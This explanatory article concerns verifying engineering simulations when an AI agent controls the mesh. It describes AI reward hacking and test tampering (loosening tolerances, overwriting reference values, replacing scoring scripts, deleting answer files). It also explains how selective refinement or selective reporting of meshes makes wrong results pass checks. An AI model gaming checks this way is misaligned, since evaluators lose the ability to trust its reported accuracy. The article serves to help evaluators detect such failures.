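# Can AI agents be trusted when they control the discretization their own outputs are checked on?

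## What is a discretization, and why does it matter who chooses it?

In engineering simulation, a computer solves the equations that govern a physical object to predict how it will behave. Engineers use simulation to find out how far a bridge will bend, how much drag a car body will produce or how hot a battery will run, often before anyone has built the object. The equations describe quantities that vary continuously through space and time, but a computer can store only finitely many numbers, so every simulation replaces the continuous problem with one that has a finite number of cells, points and time steps. This replacement is called the discretization. The choice of discretization affects both the answer and what a later check of the answer can detect. For decades engineers made this choice, but it can now be made by an AI agent, which is a language model that runs programs, reads the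 results and decides what to do next.

### A bracket cut into cells

For example, an engineer might simulate a hanging bracket made of a vertical steel strap, bolted to a ceiling beam at its top, with pipes clipped along its whole length. The pipes weigh 10,000 newtons (about a metric ton), spread evenly along the strap, which has a cross-section of 100 square millimeters. The engineer runs the simulation to find the quantity of interest, which here is the highest stress (force per unit area) anywhere in the steel.

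Each slice of the strap carries all the weight below it, and steel stretches in proportion to the stress. Together, these facts give the governing equation E·S·u″(x) = −q, where u(x) is the downward displacement at distance x below the bolt, E is the stiffness of the steel, S is the cross-sectional area and q is the load per unit length. For a strap this simple, the equation has an exact solution, in which the stress falls linearly from 100 megapascals (MPa) at the bolt to zero at the lower end.

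Now suppose nobody knew that solution, as nobody would for a real bracket with bolt holes and bends. The usual tool is the finite element method, which divides the strap into n cells of equal length, together called the mesh (or grid), and assumes that displacement varies linearly within each cell. It then solves for the positions of the cell ends that balance the load. Because displacement is linear within each cell, stress is constant there, and the calculated stress in the top cell is 100 × (1 − 1/(2n)) MPa. One cell gives 50 MPa, two give 75, ten give 95 and fifty give 99. If the steel may carry no more than 80 MPa, the bracket passes a two-cell check even though its actual peak stress is 100 MPa.

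The program solved the two-cell equations exactly, so it made no mistake in reaching 75 MPa. The missing 25 MPa are discretization error, which Roy's encyclopedia entry *Verification* defines as the difference between the exact solution of the discretized equations and the exact solution of the original ones. Roy adds that it is often the largest numerical error in a simulation and hard to estimate on practical problems. Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch (2003), in *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics*, list five main sources of error in computed solutions: cells that are too coarse, time steps that are too long, iterative solvers that stop too early, rounding, and programming mistakes.

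The program also needs time steps when the load changes. If the pipes swing, it computes the state of the strap at one instant and then at the next, but it doesn't directly compute what happens in between. *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026) describes a simulation of solar panels in which the sun moved in six-minute steps, so a shadow that came and went within five minutes could be missing from the day's energy total.

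How good a mesh is depends on what it is used to calculate. The one-cell strap gets the peak stress wrong by half but gives the displacement of the lower end exactly. For this reason, the National Research Council's *Verification* (2012) found that estimating numerical accuracy is useful only for a stated quantity of interest. Totals over a whole object usually tolerate a coarser mesh than local values do. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) had this problem with a stent, a small metal tube that holds a blood vessel open. The single highest strain depended so strongly on the mesh that they scored designs on a high percentile of the strains instead. That score still moved slightly when they thinned the struts by a thousandth of a millimeter and meshed the part again, and they treat differences below 2.5% of the original score as noise.

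### Three kinds of checking

Engineers divide the checking of a simulation into code verification, solution verification and validation.

Code verification means running a program on problems with known answers to test whether it solves its equations correctly. For the bracket, an engineer would run the program on the plain strap and confirm that the error in the peak stress halves each time the number of cells doubles.

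*Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), describes solution verification as determining the numerical accuracy of an output "for the application of interest." For example, an engineer solves the real bracket, bolt holes included, on finer and finer meshes and uses the changes in peak stress to estimate how far it still is from its final value.

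Validation compares the simulation with measurements to see whether the equations describe reality. The engineer glues strain gauges to a real bracket, hangs the pipes on it and checks the readings against the prediction.

Oberkampf and colleagues quote the engineer Patrick Roache's summary: "Verification deals with mathematics; validation deals with physics." They also warn that errors can cancel and make a solution appear validated. Suppose a coarse mesh lowers the computed strain by a tenth while an overestimate of the load raises it by about as much. The simulation will match the gauge readings, but its prediction for the next bracket, with a different load, will be wrong. Verification therefore has to come before validation, and it is where the choice of mesh matters most.

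### A check that its own grid blinds

A mesh can produce an error and also hide it. Suppose the stress along one edge of a part contains a ripple A sin(10πx), where the position x runs from 0 to 1. A program stores the stress at eleven points, x = 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. At each point 10πx is a whole multiple of π, so the program records the ripple as eleven zeros and joins them with a flat line. The error along the edge is then the entire ripple, with amplitude A.

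An inspector who compares the output with a perfect reference solution at the same eleven points finds no difference, whether A is one megapascal or a thousand. Repeating the comparison at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 also finds no difference, because those points are among the original eleven. At the midpoints, 0.05, 0.15 and so on, the sine alternates between 1 and −1, so the inspector sees the full error at every point. Random points would also work. The chance that a random point shows an error below a tenth of A is about 6%, so the chance that five random points all do is about one in a million.

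Whether the eleven points are enough also depends on the quantity the engineer needs. They give the correct mean stress, because the ripple averages to zero over the edge, but their peak stress is off by A.

If an engineer picks eleven points out of habit, a ripple will line up with them exactly only by bad luck. But a process that tries many meshes and keeps the one with the best check score can produce that match without luck, because it selects for errors the check cannot detect.

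### What an AI agent chooses

Oberkampf and colleagues define the "analyst" as whoever builds the computational model, including all its physical and numerical inputs, and they say that confidence in a simulation depends partly on the analyst's skill. AI agents now do much of this job. *VFEAgent* (Zhang, Lao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that starts from an engineering drawing, works out the geometry, writes the script for a commercial finite element program, runs it and processes the output. In *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), general-purpose coding agents set up fluid-flow simulations by copying a tutorial case, editing its files, generating a mesh and using the error logs to repair failed runs.

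An agent with this much freedom makes choices at five stages, and most of them reach the check as well as the answer.

| Stage | What the agent chooses | Does the choice also affect the check? |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Which holes, corners and obstacles the model includes | Yes, if the check reuses the agent's model |
| Mesh | Size, shape and placement of the cells | Yes, directly: it fixes where values exist to compare |
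| Solver settings | Time step, type of cell, when to stop iterating | Yes: leftover solver error can blur the differences between meshes |
| Post-processing | Where to read off the result and how to average it | Yes, directly: it defines the number under test |
| Report | Which runs, plots and figures to show | Yes, if the evaluator sees only the report |

An experiment by Xiao and colleagues illustrates the geometry row. They gave an agent four problems of flow around an obstacle, and in two of them the mesh did not contain the obstacle. A stronger model completed all four. Refining the mesh would not have exposed the omission, because the solution would still have converged, but to the flow through an empty channel. An evaluator can catch this error only with a specification, which is a written statement of the problem, fixed independently of the solver, that sets out the shape, the material,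 the loads and the quantity of interest.

Post-processing can do as much damage, though it looks harmless by comparison. NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), an exercise from an association of simulation engineers, computes the bending moment at the middle of a loaded wall. On a coarse mesh, adding up the stresses across the section gives 0.087 newton-meters instead of the exact 0.260. With 32 cells along the edge, the same procedure comes within 5% of the exact value if the engineer takes the stresses at the section itself, but is still 20% off if the engineer takes them from the cells on one side of it.

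An agent doesn't have to control all five stages. In the stent study, a language model proposed the shapes, and a fixed pipeline meshed, solved and scored each one without it. Starostina and colleagues deliberately kept the agent from controlling the set-up, and the agent still lowered the strain score by 32%. When control is divided this way, it helps to distinguish the working mesh, which the agent uses to do its work, from the acceptance mesh, which the evaluator chooses for judging the result. In the ripple example, the eleven points are the working mesh, and the midpoints would make a good acceptance mesh.

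### Three ways a bad result can pass

The simplest case is honest error. On August 23, 1991, the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank in a fjord when an interior wall gave way under water pressure, at a loss of about $700 million. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) traces the collapse to two mistakes. The finite element analysis underestimated the shear force at the ends of the wall, by some 45% according to NAFEMS, which blames inadequate modeling of that region. The design rules then overestimated how much shear the wall could bear. Because the software used these wrong values to choose which of several thousand locations engineers should check by hand, it never flagged the wall. Formal quality assurance also missed the fault, although a short hand calculation gives the shear exactly. Agents are open to the same failure in self-verification,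 the checks an agent runs on its own work before submitting it. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) documents agents that submitted incorrect finite element code that had passed their own tests.

A bad result can also pass because an optimizer unintentionally exploits a numerical flaw. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes about evolving programs and simulated creatures, describes soft robots bred to move quickly across the ground. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and with the longer step, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them out with a corrective force, and the added energy let the robots vibrate across the floor.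 Evolution has no intentions, but because body size set the time step, selection for speed also changed the discretization the robots were tested on. In the solar-panel study, a search guided by a language model also exploited a numerical flaw, producing slivers thinner than a millimeter that let simulated light pass through solid material.

In the third case the agent deliberately alters the check, for example by loosening a tolerance, overwriting the reference values or replacing the scoring script. This is test tampering: changing the tests, the scoring or their environment so that a result passes. It is one form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the intended task. Drift into a numerical flaw is also reward hacking, but it leaves the check as the evaluator wrote it. Intent is harder to establish than the alteration itself,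 and an alteration can make the check useless even when it isn't deliberate. In another of the 2018 anecdotes, an evolved program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and it and its peers then received perfect scores.

### The question in exact terms

Let Q be the exact value that the specification implies for the quantity of interest, and let Q_w be the value an agent reports from its working mesh w. A check estimates the error as E_w and accepts the result if E_w is no larger than a tolerance τ. The evaluator wants to know whether the true error, |Q_w − Q|, is also no larger than τ.

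If someone with no stake in the verdict chooses w, it may be enough that a small E_w goes with a small true error on most meshes. When an agent can try many meshes and see how each one scores, this has to hold on every mesh the agent can choose. It fails for the peak stress in the ripple example, where E_w is zero and the true error is A. If the agent can edit the program that computes E_w, a pass is not evidence of a small true error on any mesh.

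This question doesn't cover validation, which tests whether the equations describe a real bracket. Someone sets the specification, the working mesh, the acceptance mesh and the program that runs the check. Which of these can an agent control while a pass still limits the error in the quantity of interest?

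## How do engineers estimate numerical error when the exact answer is unknown?

Engineers estimate numerical error from the rate at which it shrinks as the mesh gets finer, which is predictable for a correct program. They first confirm that rate through code verification, then use it in solution verification to estimate the error on the problem they care about. Roy (2004) insists on this order in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, because estimating discretization error makes no sense if coding mistakes affect it.

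### Starting from the answer

Few realistic equations have exact solutions, and those that do are often too simple to make good tests. Roy's example is the flow between two parallel plates, one of them moving. The fluid's velocity changes linearly across the gap, so the diffusion term, a second derivative, is zero everywhere. A program could compute that term wrongly and still match the exact solution. Roache (2019), in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification*, says that some early, misleading accuracy claims for commercial flow software rested on problems that also leave whole terms of the equations unused.

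The method of manufactured solutions avoids this by starting from a solution the engineer chooses. The engineer puts it into the equations and works out the extra term, called a source term, needed to make it an exact solution. The program then solves the equations with that term included on several meshes, and the engineer compares its output with the chosen solution.

Take the strap from the bracket example, with its constants set to 1 and both ends now fixed. Its equation is u″ = −s, where s is the load. If we choose u = sin(πx) as the solution, differentiating twice gives u″ = −π² sin(πx), so the load that makes this solution exact is s = π² sin(πx). The load doesn't have to match a realistic arrangement of pipes, because the test concerns only the mathematics.

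Suppose the program divides the strap into cells of width h and approximates u″ at each point from the values there and at the two neighboring points, as (u_left − 2u + u_right)/h². A series expansion shows that the error of this formula is proportional to h². The method's theoretical order is therefore 2, meaning that halving the cells should cut the error to a quarter. The observed order is the rate that the program actually achieves. When the exact solution is known, two meshes are enough to compute it:

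p = ln(E_coarse / E_fine) / ln r

Here E is the error on each mesh, and r is the refinement ratio, the coarse cell width divided by the fine one. The table gives the error at the middle of the strap for a correct program and for one that mistakenly multiplies every load by 1.01.

| Cells | Error, correct program | Observed order | Error, faulty program | Observed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.30% | – | 6.36% | – |
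| 8 | 1.30% | 2.03 | 2.31% | 1.46 |
| 16 | 0.32% | 2.01 | 1.33% | 0.80 |
| 32 | 0.08% | 2.00 | 1.08% | 0.29 |

With four cells, an error of 6.4% looks no more suspicious than one of 5.3%. With 32 cells, the faulty program is still only about 1% off, and its error has fallen at every step, so an engineer who checked only that the error was small and shrinking might accept it. But the observed order is approaching zero instead of 2, because the faulty program is converging to the wrong answer. Because the order test is this sensitive, Roy ranks it above expert judgment, measuring the error on one mesh, and checking that the error shrinks.

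The choice of solution determines what the test can detect. Under its original, evenly spread load, the strap's displacement is a parabola, and the formula above gives the exact second derivative of a parabola on any mesh, so there would be no discretization error from which to measure a rate. Roy recommends smooth functions such as sines and exponentials, with no derivative that vanishes and no term that is much larger than the others. The solution need not be realistic, but it should respect limits built into the program, such as a requirement that temperatures be positive.

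### What an order test catches and misses

Order tests can detect very small faults. According to Roache, using a less accurate formula at a single boundary point can lower the observed order of the entire solution, even when it hardly changes the size of the error. For *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2000), Knupp planted mistakes in a fluid-flow program that Salari had written, and Salari tested the altered versions without knowing what had changed. One of the 21 cases was a placebo with no mistake. By Roache's account, the tests caught all ten coding errors that would affect accuracy. Some mistakes that did not affect the order went undetected, as Salari and Knupp had expected.

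That is a strong result, but it comes from one program and one colleague's choice of mistakes. *Code-Verification Techniques for Particle-in-Cell Simulations with Direct Simulation Monte Carlo Collisions* (Freno, McDoniel and colleagues, 2026) reports a mistake that an order test on the solution can't detect. The team planted two mistakes in the collision routine of a program that models a plasma as many particles colliding at random. One was a wrong sign in the average velocity of a colliding pair. The order test exposed it because the error stopped shrinking as they refined the discretization. The other made the routine either swap the two particles' velocities or leave them alone, with equal probability. On average, this changes the velocities by the same amount as a correct collision, so the errors in position and velocity converged as they should. The team caught this mistake only by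 also comparing the angles at which particles scattered with the distribution the angles should have followed, a check that did not detect the wrong sign.

The choice of mesh can also make a program look better than it is. *A Jacobian-free Newton-Krylov method for high-order cell-centred finite volume solid mechanics* (2026) reports that, on regular meshes, a new solver for stresses in solids converged slightly faster than theory predicts, and attributes this to errors canceling between neighboring cells. To avoid this, Roy advises testing on stretched and skewed meshes, like those that real parts need.

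Some approximations don't depend on the mesh. To simulate the air around a car, an engineer has to end the model somewhere, perhaps ten car lengths away. The error from cutting it off there stays the same however fine the cells become, so an order test doesn't measure it. Roache recommends moving the boundary to see how much the answer changes.

In an earlier article, Roache wrote that once a program has passed an order test, it would take "some strange coding" to nullify the result, such as a hidden parameter limit that the test never reached. The mathematics doesn't rule out such code, so the argument assumes a programmer who only wants a working program and has little reason to write it.

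Passing the test also doesn't make any particular run accurate. *Integrating Slides, Mathematics, and Simulation in One Page* (2026) describes teaching simulations written with the help of generative AI. One of them uses a time-stepping method of order 4, and its observed orders were 4.03 and 4.01, so the code is evidently correct. When a stress test set the time step to 0.6 seconds, the same code produced an error of 1.12% and failed its accuracy check. The step was too long, which is the kind of problem solution verification is meant to detect.

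### From three meshes to an error band

On the real problem there is no exact solution to compare with, so the engineer compares results with each other. Call the results f₃ on the coarse mesh, f₂ on the medium mesh and f₁ on the fine mesh, with the same refinement ratio r between neighbors. If the error is proportional to hᵖ, each result equals the exact value plus C·hᵖ, where C is an unknown constant. That makes three equations with three unknowns: the exact value, C and p. Subtracting them in pairs removes the exact value and gives the observed order:

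p = ln[(f₃ − f₂) / (f₂ − f₁)] / ln r

Knowing p, the engineer can estimate what the result would be with infinitely small cells. This is Richardson extrapolation, after Lewis Fry Richardson, who in 1910 used it to improve stresses in a masonry dam that had been calculated by hand:

f* = f₁ + (f₁ − f₂) / (rᵖ − 1)

Suppose a part's peak stress is computed as 108, 102 and 100.5 MPa on three meshes, each with cells half as wide as the last. The differences are 6 and 1.5, and their ratio is 4, so p = ln 4 / ln 2 = 2. The extrapolated value is 100.5 − 1.5/3 = 100.0 MPa, so the estimated errors on the three meshes are 8, 2 and 0.5 MPa.

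The method would also have helped with the hanging bracket. With one, two and four cells, the computed peak stress in the strap is 50, 75 and 87.5 MPa. The observed order is 1 and the extrapolated value is 100 MPa, which is the true value because the error in this example is exactly proportional to the cell width. Three crude meshes would have been enough to show that the strap exceeds its 80 MPa limit.

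In practice the extrapolated value is itself only an estimate, and the true value may lie on either side of it. Roache proposed the grid convergence index (GCI) in 1994 to turn the estimate into an error band around the fine-mesh result, using a safety factor F:

GCI = F × |(f₂ − f₁) / f₁| / (rᵖ − 1)

For the three stresses above, the relative difference between the two finest results is 1.5/100.5, or 1.49%, and rᵖ − 1 is 3. With F = 1.25, the GCI is 0.62%, or 100.5 ± 0.6 MPa. With F = 3, the GCI is 1.49%, or 100.5 ± 1.5 MPa. Roache recommends F = 3 when an engineer has only two meshes and must assume the order, and F = 1.25 when three meshes give an observed order that matches the theoretical one, as they do here.

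Engineers sometimes report the difference between the results on two meshes as the error, without dividing by rᵖ − 1. Roy shows how misleading this can be. A 5% difference implies an error of 0.71% for a third-order method when the cell size is halved, but 9.1% for a first-order method with a refinement ratio of 1.5. *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, an NPARC Alliance tutorial on a NASA website, points out that anyone who wants a small difference can get one by barely refining the mesh.

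The safety factors come from experience, not from a proof. Roy explains that with F = 1, the true value has only about an even chance of falling inside the band. The factor of 1.25 is meant to raise that to about 95%, a figure that Weinmeister and Sanjaya (2024), in *Successive Procedure for Solution Verification Based on User Needs*, attribute to Roache's expert judgment. Roy cites two studies that tested this factor on fluid-flow problems. Both found that it worked well, although the study that used at least sixteen meshes per case found this on the finer meshes. A GCI is therefore a well-tested rule of thumb, but a guaranteed bound on the error requires other methods.

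### When the formulas hold

The formulas assume that the engineer refines the mesh systematically, shrinking the cells by the same factor everywhere and in every direction without worsening their shapes. Adding cells only where the stress is of interest breaks this rule. With a regular mesh, the easiest way to comply is to build the finest mesh first and then delete every other grid line. This takes a lot of computation, since halving the cell width in three dimensions multiplies the number of cells by eight. Engineers can use a refinement ratio r smaller than 2, but if r is too close to 1, other errors hide the difference between the results. The NPARC tutorial sets a minimum of 1.1, while ASME's standard for flow simulation, V&V 20, recommends more than 1.3.

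The results also have to lie in the asymptotic range, where the cells are small enough that the leading error term, C·hᵖ, dominates all the others. On coarser meshes, the other terms distort the observed order. In the solid-mechanics paper, one version of the solver converged at third order on coarse meshes but at second order on finer ones. Someone who used only the coarse meshes would have assumed too fast a rate and underestimated the error. Sharp features make the range hard to reach. Diskin, Thomas and colleagues (2015) ran three widely used flow programs on several families of meshes around a wing section. The results appeared to approach the same limit in different ways, and the resolution near sharp features such as the wing's trailing edge was a major factor. Roy warns that no safety factor is sure to be large enough for results far outside the asymptotic range.

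Engineers can easily believe that a result is in the asymptotic range without having tested it. In the NPARC tutorial's example, three meshes give 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050 for the share of pressure that an engine inlet preserves. The observed order is 1.79 and the GCI is 0.10%. The tutorial then divides the GCI of the coarser pair of meshes by rᵖ times the GCI of the finer pair, gets 1.002, and takes this as a sign that the solutions are well within the asymptotic range. But when p comes from the same three results, that ratio always simplifies to f₁/f₂, the finest result divided by the next finest. It is therefore close to 1 whenever those two results are close together, whatever the true error is. An observed order near the theoretical one is better evidence, and a fourth mesh is better still, because the formulas may not fit all four results. According to Weinmeister and Sanjaya's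 summary, V&V 20 calls for four meshes to show that the observed order is constant.

Finally, errors from iteration and rounding must be much smaller than the discretization error. Most programs solve the discretized equations by repeatedly improving a guess, and someone has to decide when to stop. Roy's rule is that the error left at that point should be at least 100 times smaller than the discretization error. The margin is needed because the formulas use small differences between results. If the solver stopped early on the medium mesh in the stress example and returned 102.5 MPa instead of 102, this half-percent shift would lower the observed order from 2 to 1.46 and move the extrapolated value from 100.0 to 99.4 MPa.

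Engineers decide when to stop iterating by watching the residual, which is what remains when they put the current guess back into the discretized equations. The residual differs from the error in the quantity of interest, so they need to find out how the two are related. Roy describes a simulation of flow through a bed of small spheres, in which engineers wanted the pressure gradient to within 0.01%. They ran one case until the residual was ten million times smaller than at the start, treated that result as exact, and found that a millionfold reduction would have been enough. Roache warns that the default stopping rules in commercial flow programs are often highly inadequate.

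### When results oscillate or diverge

A mesh study can also fail visibly. If the results go up and then down as the mesh gets finer, f₃ − f₂ and f₂ − f₁ have opposite signs, and p can't be computed because its formula would need the logarithm of a negative number. If the differences grow instead of shrinking, p is negative and the results are diverging. In either case, the error isn't behaving as C·hᵖ, perhaps because the meshes are too coarse, the refinement is uneven or the solver stopped early. Results can oscillate even when the code is correct. Some programs use a first-order formula for one term and a second-order formula for another, and if the two errors have opposite signs, the result can turn around as one error overtakes the other.

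A widely used ASME formula can hide this warning. TMR's *Summary of Uncertainty Procedure* (2018), from a website of reference cases for turbulence models, notes that the formula takes an absolute value when it computes p, so a negative order becomes positive. If the earlier stress example is reversed, the results from coarse to fine are 100.5, 102 and 108 MPa. The differences grow from 1.5 to 6 MPa, and the observed order is −2. Taking the absolute value changes the order to 2 and gives a GCI of 2.3%, which looks acceptable even though the results change more with each refinement. TMR therefore keeps the sign and reports no GCI for diverging or oscillating results.

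For oscillating results, TMR also mentions Eça and Hoekstra's more cautious option of taking three times the largest difference between any two results. For results of 102, 99 and 100.5 MPa, this gives a band of 9.0%. Ignoring the change of sign and using the usual formula would give 1.9%.

An observed order that is too high is also a bad sign, even though it makes the estimated error smaller. Weinmeister and Sanjaya describe a second-order program that computes the pressure drop across a valve as 10, 12 and 13.2 kilopascals on three meshes with a refinement ratio of 1.3. The observed order is 1.95, and the error band on the coarsest mesh is 6.25 kilopascals. If the middle result is 12.2 instead of 12, the observed order rises to 3, which a second-order program shouldn't be able to reach, yet the band shrinks to 5.04 kilopascals. They recommend adding another mesh whenever the observed order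 is below 0.5 or more than 5% above the theoretical order.

### Conservation, energy and symmetry checks

Some checks need only one mesh. A conservation check compares totals that must balance under physical laws. The forces holding up a part have to equal its load, and the fluid leaving a pipe has to equal the fluid entering it, unless some builds up inside. In the bracket example, the bolt has to carry 10,000 newtons. If the program reports 20,000, someone has probably entered the load twice. A mesh study would never reveal this mistake, because the results would still converge, but to the answer for twice the load.

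But many programs balance these totals automatically on any mesh. If the strap is modeled as a single cell, the finite element method assigns half the load to each end, so 5,000 newtons go straight to the bolt and the other 5,000 reach it through the steel. The computed bolt force is the correct 10,000 newtons, but the computed peak stress is 50 MPa instead of 100.

The energy balance also misses the error here. The energy stored in the stretched steel should equal the work done by the load, and with one cell the two agree exactly, but both are 25% too low. Energy checks are more useful when things move, because a time step that is too long or a badly handled collision can create energy from nothing. Tracking the total energy could have exposed the soft robots that drew energy from the simulator's corrective forces.

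The two planted mistakes in the plasma program show the same limits. The wrong sign changes the total momentum of a colliding pair, so a momentum check would catch it. Swapping the velocities of two identical particles leaves momentum and energy unchanged, so neither a momentum check nor an energy check would catch it. For similar reasons, a program that conserves a quantity by design still needs an order test. *A global mass-preserving numerical method for low-Mach-number real-gas flows in closed systems* (2026) presents a method designed to preserve the total mass of gas in a sealed container, but still uses manufactured solutions to verify how the program couples the gas's pressure to its motion.

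Engineers can check whether a solution has the symmetry expected from the problem. If a part and its loads are mirror images about a center line, the stresses should normally be too. Galbraith and Olliver Gooch (2016) report in *HOW4 Verification*, slides from a workshop on flow simulation, that two groups corrected their force calculation because it gave a nonzero lift, apparently in a case where symmetry ruled out any lift. The check finds wrong signs, misplaced supports and lopsided meshes, but not errors that are the same on both sides, such as a uniformly coarse mesh or a stiffness that is wrong throughout. Some symmetric problems also have asymmetric solutions. For example, the wake behind a round post can swing from side to side.

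### Who supplies what each check needs

Each of these methods depends on something a person or an agent has to provide. Order tests are the easiest for an outsider to run. As NAFEMS notes in describing a book on the subject, they don't require the source code, so the end user can run them on a problem with a known exact solution. For a manufactured solution, the program also has to accept an arbitrary source term. A mesh study depends much more on whoever sets up the simulation, because that person or agent makes all the meshes.

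| Method | What it detects | What it needs | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactured solution with order test | Coding mistakes that change the rate of convergence | A chosen solution, its source term and two or more meshes | The developer, or an outside tester if the program accepts source terms |
| Mesh study with Richardson extrapolation and GCI | The likely size of the discretization error in one quantity of interest | Three systematically refined meshes, preferably four | Whoever builds the meshes, usually the analyst or agent |
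| Residual check | A solver that stopped too early | Residuals, and one run continued much further | The program reports them; the analyst or agent decides when to stop |
| Conservation check | Missing or doubled loads, leaks and some coding mistakes | Totals that the result must match | The specification gives the loads; the program gives the computed totals |
| Energy balance | Energy that the simulation creates or loses by mistake | Stored energy, work and losses over time | The program, if the analyst or agent records them |
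| Symmetry check | Wrong signs, misplaced supports and lopsided meshes | A problem whose solution should be symmetric | The specification, or an evaluator who designs a symmetric test case |

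## How can a wrong result pass a mesh study?

A wrong result can pass a mesh study if the refinement skips the cells that cause the error. The results then converge at the expected rate, but to the wrong number. An engineer can do this by accident, and anyone who picks the meshes after seeing the results can do it on purpose.

### Refining the wrong cells

Suppose a steel plate with a small hole is under tension, and its true peak stress, at the edge of the hole, is 100 MPa. An engineer covers the plate with 1,000 cells, each 4 millimeters wide, and gets 108 MPa. Nearly all of the error comes from the 40 cells around the hole, where the stress changes fastest. The engineer then refines the mesh twice, each time halving the width of all the cells except those 40.

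| Mesh | Cell width at the hole | Cell width elsewhere | Error from cells at the hole | Error from other cells | Computed peak stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 4 mm | 4 mm | 7.867 MPa | 0.133 MPa | 108.000 MPa |
| Medium | 4 mm | 2 mm | 7.867 MPa | 0.033 MPa | 107.900 MPa |
| Fine | 4 mm | 1 mm | 7.867 MPa | 0.008 MPa | 107.875 MPa |

The results differ by 0.1 and 0.025 MPa, a ratio of 4, so the observed order is 2, as it should be for a second-order program. With a safety factor of 1.25, the GCI is about 0.01%, but the actual error is 7.9%.

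If the engineer had halved every cell, the results would have been 108, 102 and 100.5 MPa, as in the earlier stress example, with a GCI of 0.62%. That error band is more than sixty times as wide as the one from the engineer's actual study, although the final answer is about sixteen times as accurate. Anyone who compared the two studies by their GCIs would trust the less accurate one.

The engineer broke the condition that refinement must be uniform. Roy works through the algebra for a similar case, refining the mesh in only one direction. The error from the other direction stays constant, so Richardson extrapolation yields the exact value plus that constant. On the plate, the constant is the 7.867 MPa error from the cells at the hole.

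Roy recommends refining one direction at a time to find which one contributes most of the error, and an outsider can use the same idea to expose the problem here. Halving only the 40 cells at the hole in the finest mesh lowers the peak stress by 5.9 MPa, to about 102 MPa. This takes only one extra run, but the outsider needs the mesh and a working copy of the simulation.

A table of cell counts wouldn't show that the mesh around the hole was not refined. The three meshes have 1,000, 3,880 and 15,400 cells. For irregular meshes in two dimensions, engineers often calculate the refinement ratio as the square root of the ratio of cell counts. Here that gives 1.97 and 1.99, which looks as if cell widths were halved everywhere. An outsider with the mesh files could compare local cell widths instead, and would find a ratio of 2 over most of the plate and 1 around the hole.

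A map of the estimated error would also point to the hole, if it comes from the right method. According to Roy, the most widely used estimators for finite elements smooth the computed gradients, such as stresses, over patches of neighboring cells. Large gaps between the smoothed and original values suggest a large error. But the basic versions estimate the error in the total energy, and converting that to an error in peak stress requires a rule of thumb. A map of the changes from one mesh to the next would be misleading, because the stress at the hole barely changes when the cells there stay the same.

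The same failure can happen without any selection. Roy notes that refinement can lose the shape of an object's surface. Suppose a mesh represents a round bar as an octagon with its corners on the circle, and the software refines the mesh by splitting cells without going back to the original drawing. The bar remains an octagon with 90% of the true cross-sectional area, so under a given pull, the average stress will be 11% too high on every mesh.

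### Choosing which meshes to report

Results from meshes that are all too coarse can also agree with each other. In another constructed example, the true drag on an object is 100 newtons, and part of it comes from a thin layer of slow fluid along the surface. Five meshes, each with cells half as wide as the last, give 91, 94, 94.75, 97.5 and 99.2 newtons. The first three meshes are too coarse to capture the layer. Their results have an observed order of 2 and a GCI of 0.33%, although the third result is more than 5% too low. An engineer who has enough computing time for only three meshes would report these results in good faith, and the report would be identical to one from someone who ran all five and left out the last two.

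Real results on coarse meshes can be just as misleading. When NAFEMS calculated the bending moment in a wall from the stresses on one side of a section, the error was larger with four cells per edge than with two. Shock waves in air cause a more lasting problem, because they are so thin that few simulations can resolve them. Roy cites work suggesting that simulations of frictionless flow with shocks converge at first order, whatever the method's theoretical order. An engineer who halves the cell size once and assumes second order will estimate the error on the finer mesh as a third of the difference between the two results, when it is the whole difference. Roache's safety factor of 3 for two-mesh studies is just enough to cover this mistake, but a factor of 1.25 isn't.

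Roy warns that error estimates may behave randomly far outside the asymptotic range, so someone who tries many mesh studies can find one that looks good. Suppose the results scatter independently, following a bell curve. Three results on meshes with a refinement ratio of 2 then have about a 0.7% chance of giving an observed order within 5% of 2. With a hundred separate sets of three, the chance that at least one passes is about 50%. That set will probably have a small GCI too, because an order near 2 requires the last difference between results to be only about a quarter of the one before. An evaluator can prevent this by fixing the meshes before anyone sees a result, or detect it by getting a complete log of the runs.

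### Sharp corners

Sometimes the results have no correct value to approach. In the equations for an elastic solid, the stress at a perfectly sharp internal corner is normally infinite, but every mesh gives a finite number. Near a right-angled corner, the stress varies roughly as the distance from the corner to the power −0.46, so halving the cell size raises the computed peak by about 37%. Three meshes might give 100, 137 and 188 MPa. If the steel's allowable stress is 150 MPa, the part passes on the first two meshes and fails on the third.

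A proper mesh study reveals the problem, because the differences between successive results grow and the observed order is negative. But if the engineer refines the mesh everywhere except at the corner, the peak stress settles at a value that depends on the size of the corner cells. The results seem to have converged even though the true peak stress doesn't exist.

Real corners are slightly rounded, so the specification can state the radius, and the engineer can use cells small enough to follow the curve. Another option is to choose a quantity that stays finite, such as the total force across a section. Adding up the stresses to get that force can still give a wrong value, as it did in the NAFEMS exercise. For a section with a sharp corner at one end, NAFEMS instead used the forces at the corners of the cells. These forces always balance the load, so they gave the exact shear force on every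 mesh.

### Tuning the mesh to a measurement

An engineer can also adjust the mesh until the simulation matches an experiment, which produces the kind of canceling errors described earlier. Suppose the pipes on the hanging bracket weigh 5% less than specified. A gauge at the bolt then reads 95 MPa, while the exact solution for the specified weight is 100 MPa. A mesh with ten cells gives 95 MPa, which matches the gauge exactly.

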